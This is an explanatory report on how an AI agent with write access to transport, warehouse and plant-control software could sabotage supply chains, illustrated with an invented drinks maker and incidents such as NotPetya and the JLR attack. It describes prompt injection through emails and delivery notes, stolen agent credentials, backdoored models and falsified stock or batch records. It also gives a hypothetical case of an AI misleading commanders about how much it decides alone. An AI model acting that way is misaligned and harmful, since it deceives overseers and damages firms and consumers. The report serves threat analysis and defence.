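# Sabotage of supply chains by an AI system with access to transport and manufacturing

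## The scenario and the software it concerns

A supply chain is the set of firms, vehicles, warehouses and machines that turns raw materials into goods and carries them to buyers. Software plans and records much of this work, and some software also controls equipment directly, such as valves or the fans of a cold room. Firms have begun to connect this software to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools. The harm an agent could do to a firm depends largely on its write access, which is permission to change data or send commands rather than only read data.

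In the sabotage scenario, one AI system holds or gains authority over assets in several parts of a supply chain and uses them to harm the owners of those assets or other people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a national-scale version, RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Cross-domain sabotage is deliberate damage that uses assets in one domain, such as transport, to harm another, such as manufacturing, or that strikes several domains together.

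This scenario differs from a hacked warehouse because the AI system has access to several parts of the supply chain. People in logistics catch errors by comparing records from different systems, such as the truck's position with the delivery booking, or the booking with the count on the dock. If one AI system can write to all of these systems, the records can match and still be wrong.

"Deliberate" is an awkward word for software, but it need only mean that a person or machine chose an action because it would cause damage. It is an accident if an agent sends a truck to the wrong depot because two depots share a name.

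### Where the aim comes from

In an AI-assisted attack, a person who wants to cause damage uses an AI system to do it. The attacker's AI starts with no authorized access to the firm's systems, so someone has to break in or steal a password before it can direct any trucks.

An outsider can hijack a firm's own AI agent and use the authority the firm has already given it against the firm. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text into material the agent reads, such as a carrier's email or the notes field of a delivery slip, and the agent treats it as an instruction. *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents in operation, explains that this matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because poisoned text typically leads a chatbot to give one bad answer, whereas the material an agent reads works as a "control signal" for its plans and its use of tools. Attackers can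 also steal the digital tokens an agent uses to log in to other services. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that the thief then gains the agent's authority over those services.

The AI system may also pursue a result that nobody inside or outside the firm asked for. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats this as loss of control and distinguishes it from malicious use, where the threat actor is a human. In one of its hypothetical examples, a defence ministry gives an AI system access to inventory databases, procurement, transport networks and budget tools after little adversarial testing. The system pursues efficiency aggressively, reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessments and makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended. When they question it, it produces justifications that satisfy them but obscure how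 much it is deciding alone. Over six months, operations come to depend on its outputs so heavily that overriding it would be disruptive, and the shortage at forward positions is discovered only in combat.

Whether that counts as sabotage is arguable. The system in the story is pursuing a target its owner set, and the shortage is a by-product. In a stricter example, the system would cut supplies to serve some end of its own. The owner may not be able to tell the two cases apart for a long time, since every login is legitimate and there is no intruder to find. Bollinger and colleagues think the ministry's system needs only capabilities that already exist. This is a judgement about feasibility, and when they published in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed loss-of-control incident to check their threat models against.

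### An invented drinks maker

To illustrate the software, this section uses a small imaginary firm that makes soft drinks and chilled juice at one plant. The plant runs round the clock and fills 240,000 bottles a day. All its bottles come from one supplier, and it keeps two days' worth of empties. Finished drinks go to one warehouse next door, which holds five days' output, or 1.2 million bottles. A fifth of that stock is juice, kept in a cold store. The firm's own twelve trucks carry everything, bringing in about six loads of empty bottles and taking out eight loads of drinks each day.

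### One order, from sale to delivery

Engineers usually sort factory software into levels using ISA-95, a set of standards from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The levels run from 0, the physical process, to 4, business planning and logistics.

Suppose a supermarket chain orders 60,000 bottles from a drinks maker on Monday for delivery on Friday, half soft drinks and half juice. A clerk enters the order in the planning software at level 4, typically an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. The trade magazine Control Global wrote in 2008 that ERP sets the basic production schedule, the use of materials, shipping and inventory levels. The drinks maker has the soft drinks in stock, but other customers have already claimed the juice. So the software schedules a run of 30,000 bottles of juice for Wednesday and raises a purchase order for more empty bottles. That purchase order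 leads another firm, the bottle supplier, to start a moulding machine.

Transport management software assigns a truck to each load and sets its route and departure time, which a driver then follows. Warehouse management software sets where each pallet is stored and the order in which pallets leave, and a forklift driver follows the instructions on a screen. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a reference page from an industry body for data-exchange standards, lists warehouse systems among those that exchange information within level 3 and between levels 3 and 4. Transport software belongs at about the same level, since it also schedules work over hours and days.

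On Wednesday the manufacturing execution system, at level 3, puts the schedule into effect by selecting the recipe, tank and crew for the run. It also determines whether the laboratory's results allow the batch to leave. Workers connect the tank and the line starts. According to the OPC Foundation, "real-time" information at level 3 arrives a few seconds after an event on the shop floor, while at level 4 the term also covers figures that arrive daily or a few hours after a shift ends.

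Operators run the line through the supervisory system, software that lets them monitor and command many controllers. Engineers often call it SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves that term for systems that control dispersed assets, such as pipelines and railways, and calls the equivalent within one site a distributed control system. At this layer, operators mostly choose setpoints, the target values that controllers are designed to hold, such as the temperature of the juice during treatment or the speed of the bottles.

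ISA lists SCADA at level 3, while Control Global lists it at level 2. If a firm plans to give an AI "level 3 access", which numbering it follows determines whether that access includes the power to change setpoints.

The controller is the industrial computer that directly runs a machine, often a programmable logic controller (PLC). NIST describes its work as a loop. A sensor measures the temperature of the juice and sends the value to the controller, which uses it and the setpoint, or target temperature, to calculate a correction. The controller then sends a command to an actuator, here a steam valve. The valve moves, the temperature changes, and the sensor measures again. One cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can be nested, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of another. In the cold store, a building automation system similarly adjusts the cooling when the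 air temperature drifts from its setpoint.

The safety system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit, whatever the main control system commands. NIST associates the most formal kind, the safety instrumented system, with chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites. A drinks plant would more likely have simpler devices, such as a pressure cut-out on the heater and a gas detector that shuts down the refrigeration. Engineers historically kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the controls. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device, which makes it easier to pass information to operators but reduces the separation. In either design the limits protect people and equipment, so a cold store may warm slowly and spoil the juice inside without triggering the safety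 system.

Wednesday's juice goes into the cold store overnight. On Friday morning the warehouse software releases the 60,000 bottles, two trucks carry them to the supermarket's depot, and the delivery receipt goes back to the planning software, which issues an invoice.

### IT, OT and the walls between them

The planning, transport and warehouse programs are information technology (IT), or ordinary office computing. The supervisory system, the controllers and the safety system are operational technology (OT), which NIST defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Manufacturing execution software falls between the two. OT was once isolated and used its own protocols and specialised hardware. Firms then adopted standard computers and networks for it so that they could access it remotely and connect it to their business systems. NIST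 notes that this left OT far less isolated from the outside world than the older equipment was.

The usual remedy is to divide the network by level. NIST offers two models for organising the division, ISA-95 and the older Purdue model on which it is based. Firewalls permit traffic only between neighbouring levels, so a computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at level 2 or below. NIST also suggests placing a buffer network, called a "demilitarised zone", between the office and the factory so that no traffic passes directly between them. A unidirectional gateway is stricter and lets data travel only one way, for instance out of the factory but not into it.

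Network segmentation and firewalls are a real obstacle to an outsider who has broken into the office network, but they do much less against an agent that already has authority in the planning software. The juice order crossed every boundary legitimately because each system passed an approved instruction to the next, and by Wednesday the sale had caused a steam valve to move. A false order would take the same path. Segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other, and a firewall cannot check whether a production schedule makes sense.

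OT also has different priorities from office security, which typically puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first and can tolerate some downtime. In OT, NIST puts safety first, then integrity and availability, and confidentiality last, because failures have physical consequences. A rival who reads the juice heater's temperature learns little of value, but if the heater stops mid-run, it leaves a tank of half-treated juice, and if it behaves wrongly, it can scald somebody.

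Practices for managing office computers can fail in a plant. A reboot may be unacceptable, and outages often have to be planned days or weeks ahead. Plant equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines, and sometimes runs an operating system that no longer receives security fixes. NIST says that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

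Timing further limits the choice of protections. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protective relay on a power grid that works on a four-millisecond cycle. One technique for detecting fake audio and video needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so it cannot run within that cycle, though it could still help authenticate an operator's command.

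### Stopped systems and false ones

A loss of availability means people cannot use a system or its data when they need to. A loss of integrity means the system keeps running with false data or commands. NIST's list of possible OT incidents includes both. Blocked or delayed traffic that leaves operators unable to see or control the process is a loss of availability. Unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds are a loss of integrity, as are inaccurate readings that hide those changes from operators.

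If the drinks maker's warehouse software crashes at six in the morning, everybody knows by ten past six, and people are walking the aisles with clipboards. If the software instead keeps running but shows 400,000 empty bottles when the plant has 100,000, the planners see nothing to fix and postpone the next deliveries. About ten hours later, the line runs out of bottles. The second case is an integrity attack, one that makes data or commands false while the system keeps running. It stops production and, unlike the crash, also leaves nobody sure which other figures to believe.

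An AI agent with write access is well placed to do this kind of harm because changing records is its ordinary job. Slow reporting makes a false record harder to notice. If the planning figures normally lag behind the shop floor by a shift, a mismatch between the two looks routine for hours.

### Attacks on goods and attacks on code

In computer security, "supply chain attack" usually means a software supply chain attack, in which somebody compromises a supplier's code or service to reach that supplier's customers. Software supply chains deliver program packages, plug-ins and updates. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists code repositories, package managers, model hubs and update mechanisms among the channels. AI adds new kinds of compromised component, such as a model with a hidden backdoor that is activated by a particular prompt or stage of tool use. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*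 also describes "rug-pull" attacks, in which a harmless tool becomes malicious after its users have come to trust it. Digital signatures and ingredient lists for AI software make a component's origin easier to trace, but *Agents of Chaos* cautions that they do not by themselves establish that the component will behave safely.

A tainted update to the drinks maker's route-planning program would be an attack on its software supply chain, while delaying its bottle deliveries would be an attack on its physical supply chain. An attacker could do both by using the update to hijack the firm's agent and having the agent cancel the bottle collections. But an agent pursuing an aim nobody gave it could cancel the same collections with a valid login and without any compromised code.

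## What AI systems can command in transport and factories

An agent with a valid login can cancel the drinks maker's bottle collections only if the firm lets it act without asking. Firms can give an AI roughly four grades of authority. An AI that advises produces a forecast or a plan, and a person decides whether to use it. An AI that acts after approval prepares the order or schedule but waits for a person to confirm it. An AI that acts within limits carries out its own decisions within bounds that people set beforehand, and refers everything else to them. An AI that acts freely has no bounds on its individual actions, and people see only the results.

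*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a way of acting within limits called "adjustable autonomy", in which an agent works alone in routine conditions and defers to people once uncertainty or risk passes a set threshold. In network defence, the paper's subject, an agent might handle ordinary alerts itself but ask before touching a critical system. The idea also applies to purchasing or scheduling, though the choice of threshold matters a lot. It is much easier to check whether an order costs more than €10,000 than whether the agent was uncertain, because the estimate of its uncertainty may come from the agent itself.

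### Seven uses at the drinks maker

Suppose the imaginary drinks maker brings AI into seven jobs, starting with a model that forecasts juice sales. The model only advises, since a planner reads the forecast each morning and decides what to make. But the firm could set its planning software to pick up the forecast overnight and raise purchase orders from it. The forecast could then start the bottle supplier's moulding machine without anyone making a decision. The model would have gained real authority without being changed, so a firm can't tell the model's grade of authority from the product description alone. It has to trace where the output goes and who, if anyone, stops it.

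The ordering agent may buy up to 240,000 bottles, a day's worth, on its own, and needs the buyer's approval for more. This approval is a weaker safeguard if the buyer has sixty orders to review in a morning and the agent wrote the only explanation for each. Approval works better for production scheduling because a schedule covers several days, so the production manager can review next week's runs before any of them start.

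The route planner acts within limits such as drivers' working hours and customers' delivery times. Drivers also provide an informal check, because one who sees the wrong town on the screen will probably phone the office.

Robots that move pallets need new instructions every few seconds, too often for a person to approve each instruction. The software that runs the robot fleet therefore has to act within set limits, such as how fast robots may move and where they may go when people are nearby. These limits prevent injuries but don't restrict which pallets the software sends out first.

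In process control, an AI system can change the setpoints without altering the controller's loop. For example, it can recommend a juice temperature for an operator to type in, or write the value directly to the control system. The steam valve moves the same way in both cases, and a single setting may determine whether the AI can make the change without the operator.

The seventh job is driving the trucks. Like the robots, a driverless system has to make its own decisions within limits, because people can approve a weekly schedule but not every turn of a steering wheel. AI is therefore likely to hold the most authority where decisions are small and frequent. The drinks maker has no good reason to let any of the seven systems act without limits. A system would more plausibly get that freedom through an oversight, for example if someone gave the ordering agent a buyer's login and forgot to set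 a spending limit.

### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks are an example of AI acting within limits. The US developer Aurora first deployed them in April 2025, according to the trade publication Trucking Dive. It had ten by that December, as it reported in its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and cut the number in early 2026 to free capacity for validating new routes and to prepare for new hardware.

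The main limit on these trucks is the list of routes the company has validated. Aurora (2026) announced in February that a software release was tripling its driverless network to ten routes and would let the trucks work in bad weather. One of the new routes runs 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, much farther than a human driver could cover within the legal limits on working hours. According to Trucking Dive, this was the fourth software release since the first deployment. The supplier can therefore widen the AI's authority considerably by changing the software, without visibly changing the truck.

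Some driverless trucks are also losing their human observers. Aurora wrote in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its next trucks would run without the observer a partner company had requested on earlier ones. The observer presumably did not approve each manoeuvre, since Aurora already counted the earlier runs as driverless, but a person in the cab can notice and report a truck behaving oddly.

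The AI also controls only how the truck drives, while the carrier and its dispatch software presumably still choose the load and customer. To misdirect goods on a large scale, an AI would have to control the dispatching, and that would work just as well with human drivers.

There are still very few autonomous trucks on the road. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June, and that trucks move over 30 million tons of goods across the United States every day. When Aurora launched its second generation of trucks, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the company was in a position to put hundreds on the road within the year (Aurora, 2026). *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, later reported that "more than 20" were built or in the fleet, with another 20 a week due from the start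 of December. Even on that schedule, there would be only about a hundred by the end of the year. Someone who took control of all of them could cause terrible crashes but could hardly disrupt American freight as a whole.

### How many AI systems can write to factory controls

The most direct figures for factories come from a 2026 survey of industrial organisations about AI and operational technology (OT) by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents were unsure whether theirs could.

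The 26% is a share of the deployments, not of all factories. If these deployments belonged to the 37%, then about 10% of all the organisations had an AI with write access to control systems, or as many as 19% if every "unsure" meant yes. This estimate is rough, since the 37% includes pilots and the survey may have counted operational deployments differently.

The sample is a more serious problem. Neither Help Net Security nor SANS's web page for the results, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), gives the number of respondents. Without it, nobody can say how far chance might have moved the 26%, which rests on a subset of the answers. SANS also thanks a sponsor on that page and lists the director of product marketing at OPSWAT, which sells industrial security products, as a co-presenter. That doesn't make the figures wrong. People who answer a security survey probably know their networks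 better than most, so the true share of "unsure" among factories could be higher.

The figures also do not show how much authority these systems have. An AI has write access whether it changes a temperature only after an operator clicks "accept" or does so every ten minutes by itself. "Data or commands" could also cover an AI that only posts a recommended value on the operator's screen. So 26% is better read as the share of deployments in which the connection exists. The share in which AI changes setpoints on its own must be lower, perhaps much lower.

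The "unsure" answers are arguably the more worrying result. A firm that knows its AI can write to a controller can add safeguards between the two, such as the checks on AI-generated setpoints that Michael Hoffman recommends in his report on the survey. If a firm doesn't know, it has no reason to add them. Following official US guidance would avoid much of the problem. Its preferred design, as SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* explains, sends plant data outward to separate AI systems. But most of the AI systems with write access in the SANS survey have a path from the cloud back into the plant.

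Other surveys vary widely on how common industrial AI is, mainly because they measured different things. The network equipment maker Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and found that 61% were actively deploying AI at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). That can include a camera that inspects bottles for cracks and controls nothing else. The security company Palo Alto Networks surveyed over 1,600 leaders at critical infrastructure operators and found that only 19% used AI in four or more operational areas, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

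AI agents in the strict sense look rarer still, at least in OT cybersecurity, the one field where somebody has counted them. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Takepoint, co-sponsored by two security vendors. In it, 5.0% of respondents reported agentic AI in production and another 16.2% a pilot or proof of concept. These agents watch for intruders, so the result is weak evidence about agents that order bottles. It does suggest that far fewer companies let an agent act in the plant than use AI, and that only this smaller group matters much for sabotage.

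### Why nobody has the whole path on paper

A firm may not know whether its AI can send commands to its own machines. According to Help Net Security, Hoffman's report describes a typical setup with an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment the system reaches. No single party documents whether the combination can send commands into control systems.

Whether the AI service can change the temperature of the drinks maker's juice heater depends on which login the installer gave the service two years ago. According to the AI company's manual, the service calculates a recommended temperature and makes it available to other programs. According to the cloud host's manual, messages can travel in both directions between its data centre and a gateway in the plant. In the automation vendor's manual, the gateway accepts new setpoints from any program with the right login. All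 three manuals are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them whether the AI can change the temperature, because the service's login is specific to the drinks maker's plant and no supplier would put it in a manual.

So the job falls to the owner, where it is often unclear which department should do it. The office IT team understands the cloud connection, and the OT team understands the heater. Help Net Security reports that 43% of organisations in Cisco's survey had limited or no cooperation between the two. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 74% had not integrated their IT and OT security operations. Help Net Security adds that 44% of this group blamed incompatible technology and 44% blamed differing priorities.

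Basic records are often missing too. Dragos (2025), an industrial security company, summarised SANS data from the previous year's survey, in which 31% of respondents had no central inventory of remote access points and only 10% had full visibility of the supervisory control level of their networks. A firm without a list of its remote connections can't tell which of them an AI uses. Nozomi Networks reports that only 11.9% of respondents in the Takepoint survey had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly affect a physical process, safety systems or whether the plant keeps running. Such a map is close to the document that Hoffman found missing.

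Even a good map would need checking after every update from any of the three suppliers. For example, if the automation vendor's next update lets the gateway accept a new kind of command, the AI may gain authority that nobody at the drinks maker decided to give it.

### One supplier, many owners

So far the AI has worked for one firm. Authority becomes concentrated when many firms each give the same supplier or AI limited control over their equipment or records. For example, the drinks maker, the bottle supplier and the supermarket might all let a shared logistics platform book their trucks. If one AI agent handles all the platform's bookings, it can affect all three firms at once, although none of them agreed to an AI with power over the whole chain. This follows from how such platforms could work, but none of the surveys above measured how many firms share a platform or how much its AI is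 allowed to do for them.

Remote maintenance has a similar effect. A vendor that services machines at forty plants needs access to all forty, and an AI that the vendor uses for diagnosis or repair may get the same access. There is decent evidence that outside access is a weak point. Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year* reports that half of the incidents in SANS's 2025 survey of more than 330 professionals began with unauthorised external access. SANS also warns that intruders' access can persist after discovery, because removing it takes coordination with the people running the plant as well as technical work. These findings concern the exposure of individual plants and don't show how many plants a typical vendor can reach, or with what permissions.

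SANS has come closer to measuring dependence on vendors. In its separate 2026 survey of 696 practitioners, 58% said they would be down within a year if their primary automation vendor disappeared, and 10% said they could operate indefinitely, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026). Only a fifth had a fully functional programme for managing third-party risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). These figures measure dependence, which is related to concentration but different from it. The 58% could be the same if every plant depended on a different vendor, in which case no vendor could harm more than one plant. The question was also about a vendor that disappears, whereas sabotage would involve a vendor's system that stays connected and does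 damage.

*Aurora Innovation Aktie* describes a subscription model in which customers own the trucks and Aurora supplies the driving system for a continuing fee. Charger Logistics has signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500 trucks, and Paxton reports an agreement with another carrier, Hirschbach Motor Lines, for 500 more. Two competing carriers could then own up to 1,000 trucks that depend on one company's software. A faulty or malicious fleet-wide update could affect both carriers, however carefully each protected its own computers. Installing the update on a few trucks first would give people time to notice a problem, provided it appeared early. Today at most a few dozen trucks depend on Aurora's software, and the company may not reach its target of 30,000 by 2030.

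Authority can also accumulate inside one firm, in the system that manages logins. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the survey of 696 practitioners, compromise of credentials or identities shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident, at 31%. An AI agent with administrator rights over a login system may have no direct access to a truck or a heater. But if it can create accounts and change their permissions, it could use them to get around the limits on its other access, so anyone who grades its authority should count everything those accounts could reach.

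Dependence on a shared AI service is the hardest kind of concentration to see. The drinks maker might buy its ordering agent from one company and its scheduling software from another, yet both products might send requests to the same AI model at the same cloud host. A flaw in that model could cause matching errors in the orders and the schedule, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal a bad order. Many firms probably share models this way, since building one is expensive and renting one is easy. The SANS figures show that most AI systems with write access to control systems go through the cloud, but not how many of them use the same provider. To find out whether its own products share a model, a firm would have to ask each vendor which model its product uses and where it runs, and ask again when the contract or the software changes.

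## How ordinary control functions can cause damage

Every plant needs a stop command for safety, warehouses need a way to hold back suspect pallets, and dispatchers need a way to reroute trucks. A person or an AI agent with access to these functions can do a lot of damage with them while every machine works as its maker intended.

### What a control system checks

Suppose the supervisory system at the imaginary drinks maker receives a command to stop the filling line. The software checks who sent the command (authentication) and whether the sender has permission to stop that line (authorisation). For some commands it also checks the value, such as whether a new line speed is within the range engineers set. If the command passes, the line stops. Stopping the line would be right if a guard had come loose, but very expensive in the first week of a heatwave with the warehouse nearly empty. The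 software treats both cases the same way because the command doesn't include the reason for stopping.

The same gap exists with human staff, since a production manager with a grudge could stop the line too. Firms accept that risk partly because managers give few commands, give them in view of colleagues, and could lose their jobs. Much of this protection disappears when an AI agent holds the manager's permissions and sends hundreds of commands a day.

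A firm can write some of its interests down as rules, such as a ban on stopping the line for more than an hour without a second person's agreement. Rules are harder to write for commands that are sensible only in some circumstances. Cancelling tomorrow's bottle deliveries makes sense if the plant has plenty of bottles, so a rule about cancellations would have to depend on the stock figure, which the agent may be able to change.

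People, not autonomous AI systems, carried out all the incidents in this section. The incidents therefore aren't evidence about how likely an AI is to attempt sabotage, but they are better evidence about the consequences, because a stopped production line costs its owner much the same whoever stopped it.

### Stopping work

During a stoppage, a firm loses production or deliveries but still pays wages and rent. People notice the stoppage within minutes. Stock and spare capacity limit the loss. The drinks maker keeps five days of finished drinks next door, so it might not lose any sales from a one-day stoppage. But its line already runs round the clock, so it cannot use overtime to make up the missing 240,000 bottles.

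On 27 June 2017, destructive malware known as NotPetya hit the Danish shipping company Maersk and many other companies. According to Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017), it came in through the automatic updates of MeDoc, an accounting program that firms use to file Ukrainian tax returns. This software supply chain attack soon affected physical goods. Maersk stayed in full control of its vessels, and six of its nine businesses worked normally. In the other three, a container line, a port operator and a freight forwarder, Maersk shut systems down as a precaution because they were linked across the company and to its partners.

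The ports mostly lacked information. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* describes effects at 17 terminals, where cargo work stopped or slowed severely at ports including Rotterdam and Los Angeles. Some terminals had to find extra storage space for export containers because they couldn't access the booking data. Staff improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

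Maersk contained the malware the next day and was taking bookings from existing customers the day after that. Most of the three businesses' work moved back towards normal in the week of 3 July. The length of the full repair is less clear. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later told a panel in Davos that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. The consultancy Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that restoring all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Both could be true if the ten days covered only the systems that Maersk needed most. Neither figure comes from an audit, and Deloitte was advertising its own services.

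Snabe also said that volume fell by only 20% while the company was working essentially without IT. This roughly fits the accounts, since a 20% fall over ten days would take about 2% off a quarter's volume. CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, a logistics institute's copy of Maersk's next results, gives a drop of 2.5% for the container line and attributes it to the recovery effort. According to the same results, the attack cost $250–300 million, or about 3% of the previous quarter's revenue of $9.6 billion. Maersk did not have to lower its profit forecast for the year.

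The British car maker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) fared much worse in 2025. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 2 September said that the company had responded to an attack by "proactively shutting down our systems", and that the incident had severely disrupted production and sales. Production had stopped the day before. JLR began a phased restart on 8 October, after about five weeks (JLR 2025), and output took about another five weeks to return to normal, by mid-November (JLR 2026).

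JLR restored its operations in stages. *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) reports that by 25 September the company had increased its computing capacity for invoices so that it could clear overdue payments to suppliers. A parts centre was also returning to full operation so that garages could repair customers' cars. The company restarted the system for selling vehicles to dealers, which brought in cash, before it resumed making new cars.

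The cost depends on which losses are counted. JLR recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs in the quarter to September and £64 million in the next, a total of £260 million. DIGIT, a technology news site, notes that the £196 million leaves out lost sales. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit that assesses cyber events in the UK, tried to include them. The BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reports that the Centre estimated the total loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. More than half of that fell on JLR, and most of the rest on its suppliers. The Centre found that the "vast majority" of the loss came from lost manufacturing output, according to the German broadcaster DW.

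The Centre made its estimate while JLR was still recovering and had not said what kind of attack it had suffered. The researchers therefore had to make assumptions about the attack, and these affect the estimate because a firm can recover from data theft much more easily than from malware that scrambles or destroys its computers. The figure of £1.9 billion is still the best available, but the range around it is probably too narrow.

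JLR's profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million in the year to March 2026. JLR (2026) attributed part of the fall to US tariffs, a difficult Chinese market and the planned end of its older Jaguar models, so the annual figures could exaggerate the damage from the production stoppage. The quarterly revenue figures are more informative. Revenue was 24% lower than a year earlier in the quarter when production stopped, and 39% lower in the next, when it restarted. Production was still recovering for half of the later quarter, and finished cars then had to travel to buyers around the world. Tariffs and the other problems account for some of the lost revenue, but a firm can keep losing sales long after its machines are running again.

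At both Maersk and JLR, the company itself switched off many of its systems, because managers no longer knew which computers they could trust and judged that stopping was safer than carrying on. An AI agent with access to many systems could cause a long stoppage in the same way, without sending a stop command. If the drinks maker discovers that its scheduling agent has been falsifying one set of records, it may have to stop and check everything else the agent could write to.

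### Stoppages through a shared supplier

A firm can also lose its software when someone attacks the company that supplies it. Blue Yonder is a US company whose programs plan stock and run warehouses for retailers and manufacturers. In November 2024, ransomware (malware that locks data until the victim pays) disrupted the service that hosted these programs for its customers. The coffee chain Starbucks had to work out some employees' hours by hand, and the British supermarket Morrisons fell back on a backup process for its fresh food warehouses. About two weeks later, Blue Yonder had restored the service for some customers and was still working on others.

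In September 2025, ransomware hit the shared check-in and boarding software that the US aviation supplier Collins Aerospace provides to airlines. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, confirmed the cause. Passengers at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin queued while staff checked them in by hand, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The aircraft were fit to fly, but the airports had no quick way to match passengers and bags to flights, much as Maersk's terminals had lacked the booking data for their containers.

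The airlines and shops could not repair the fault themselves because it was in a supplier's computers, so they could only work around it and wait. The total cost of either incident is hard to establish because the losses are spread across many customers. The supplier may lose relatively little. RTX, which owns Collins Aerospace, told investors that it did not expect the attack to have a material effect on its results.

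These incidents partly support the worry about concentrated authority. Both suppliers' services became unavailable, and customers knew immediately. An AI agent on a shared platform could instead keep the service running and give every customer slightly bad instructions. Neither incident provides evidence about how long customers would take to notice that.

### Misdirecting goods

Goods sent to the wrong place are usually intact, but the firm loses time and transport capacity, and the customer goes without them. At the drinks maker, a truck that takes 30,000 bottles of juice to the wrong depot might be back the next day. The juice would be a day closer to its expiry date, and the supermarket would have an empty shelf.

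People waiting for goods usually notice when they don't arrive. A missing delivery to a busy shop is therefore easy to detect, but spare parts sent to the wrong warehouse may sit there until a machine breaks months later. The physical limits of transport also make sabotage harder. A truck can be in only one place at a time, and dozens of people see a large shipment on its way. To misdirect thousands of loads, a saboteur would have to give thousands of drivers and dock workers instructions that each looked normal.

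A harmful release of goods can look routine, as a case at the port of Antwerp shows. In 2013 Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that drug traffickers had hired hackers to break into computer systems at the port over about two years. The traffickers hid drugs in legitimate shipments, and the hackers found out where the containers were and how to get them released. Drivers then collected the containers before the owners did. The port's release procedure worked as designed each time, handing the container to whoever had the right details. Staff became suspicious when whole containers disappeared.

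The traffickers needed to steal only a small number of containers, and they wanted as few people as possible to notice. The case is good evidence that a false collection can pass the normal checks, but weak evidence that anyone could misdirect enough freight to stop factories. Maersk's stranded export containers are closer to that scale, although nobody chose where they ended up.

### Spoiling quality

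A plant can also keep running but make defective products. The firm then loses the batch and may have to recall goods it has already sold. If the product is food or medicine, it can harm customers.

The cost depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the fault. Suppose the drinks maker produces 48,000 bottles of juice a day, a fifth of its output, and a fault starts to affect the taste. If the laboratory catches it on the first day, the firm throws away at most that day's juice. If the laboratory takes five days, the firm may have to throw away all 240,000 bottles in the cold store. After that, the faulty juice is in shops and kitchens, and the firm has to find it as well as replace it.

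Laboratory tests and batch records, which show which bottles came from which tank, are the main limits on the damage. They work well as long as the AI can't change them. An AI with write access to the manufacturing execution system, which clears each batch to leave the plant, could release a bad batch. It could also hold back good batches, which would waste juice but endanger nobody, and would probably look like excessive caution.

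Public cases of deliberate spoilage through software are much harder to find than cases of stoppages. Such spoilage may be rare, since a criminal gang can make more money by locking a firm's computers than by ruining its products. But some cases could be hidden, because a spoiled batch looks like an ordinary mistake. A firm that discovered sabotage would also have little reason to disclose that its product had been unsafe. The shortage of known cases is therefore only moderately reassuring.

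### Damaging equipment

Broken equipment can take longer to replace than software takes to restore, and a violent failure can injure people. Operators may see, hear or be alerted to the problem by an alarm. Slow damage is harder to recognise because machines also wear out in normal use.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware built to take over industrial controllers. Experts believe it was aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin gas at high speed to separate the useful uranium from the rest. Stuxnet used one of the most ordinary control functions, setting the speed of a motor, to make the motors run at harmful speeds.

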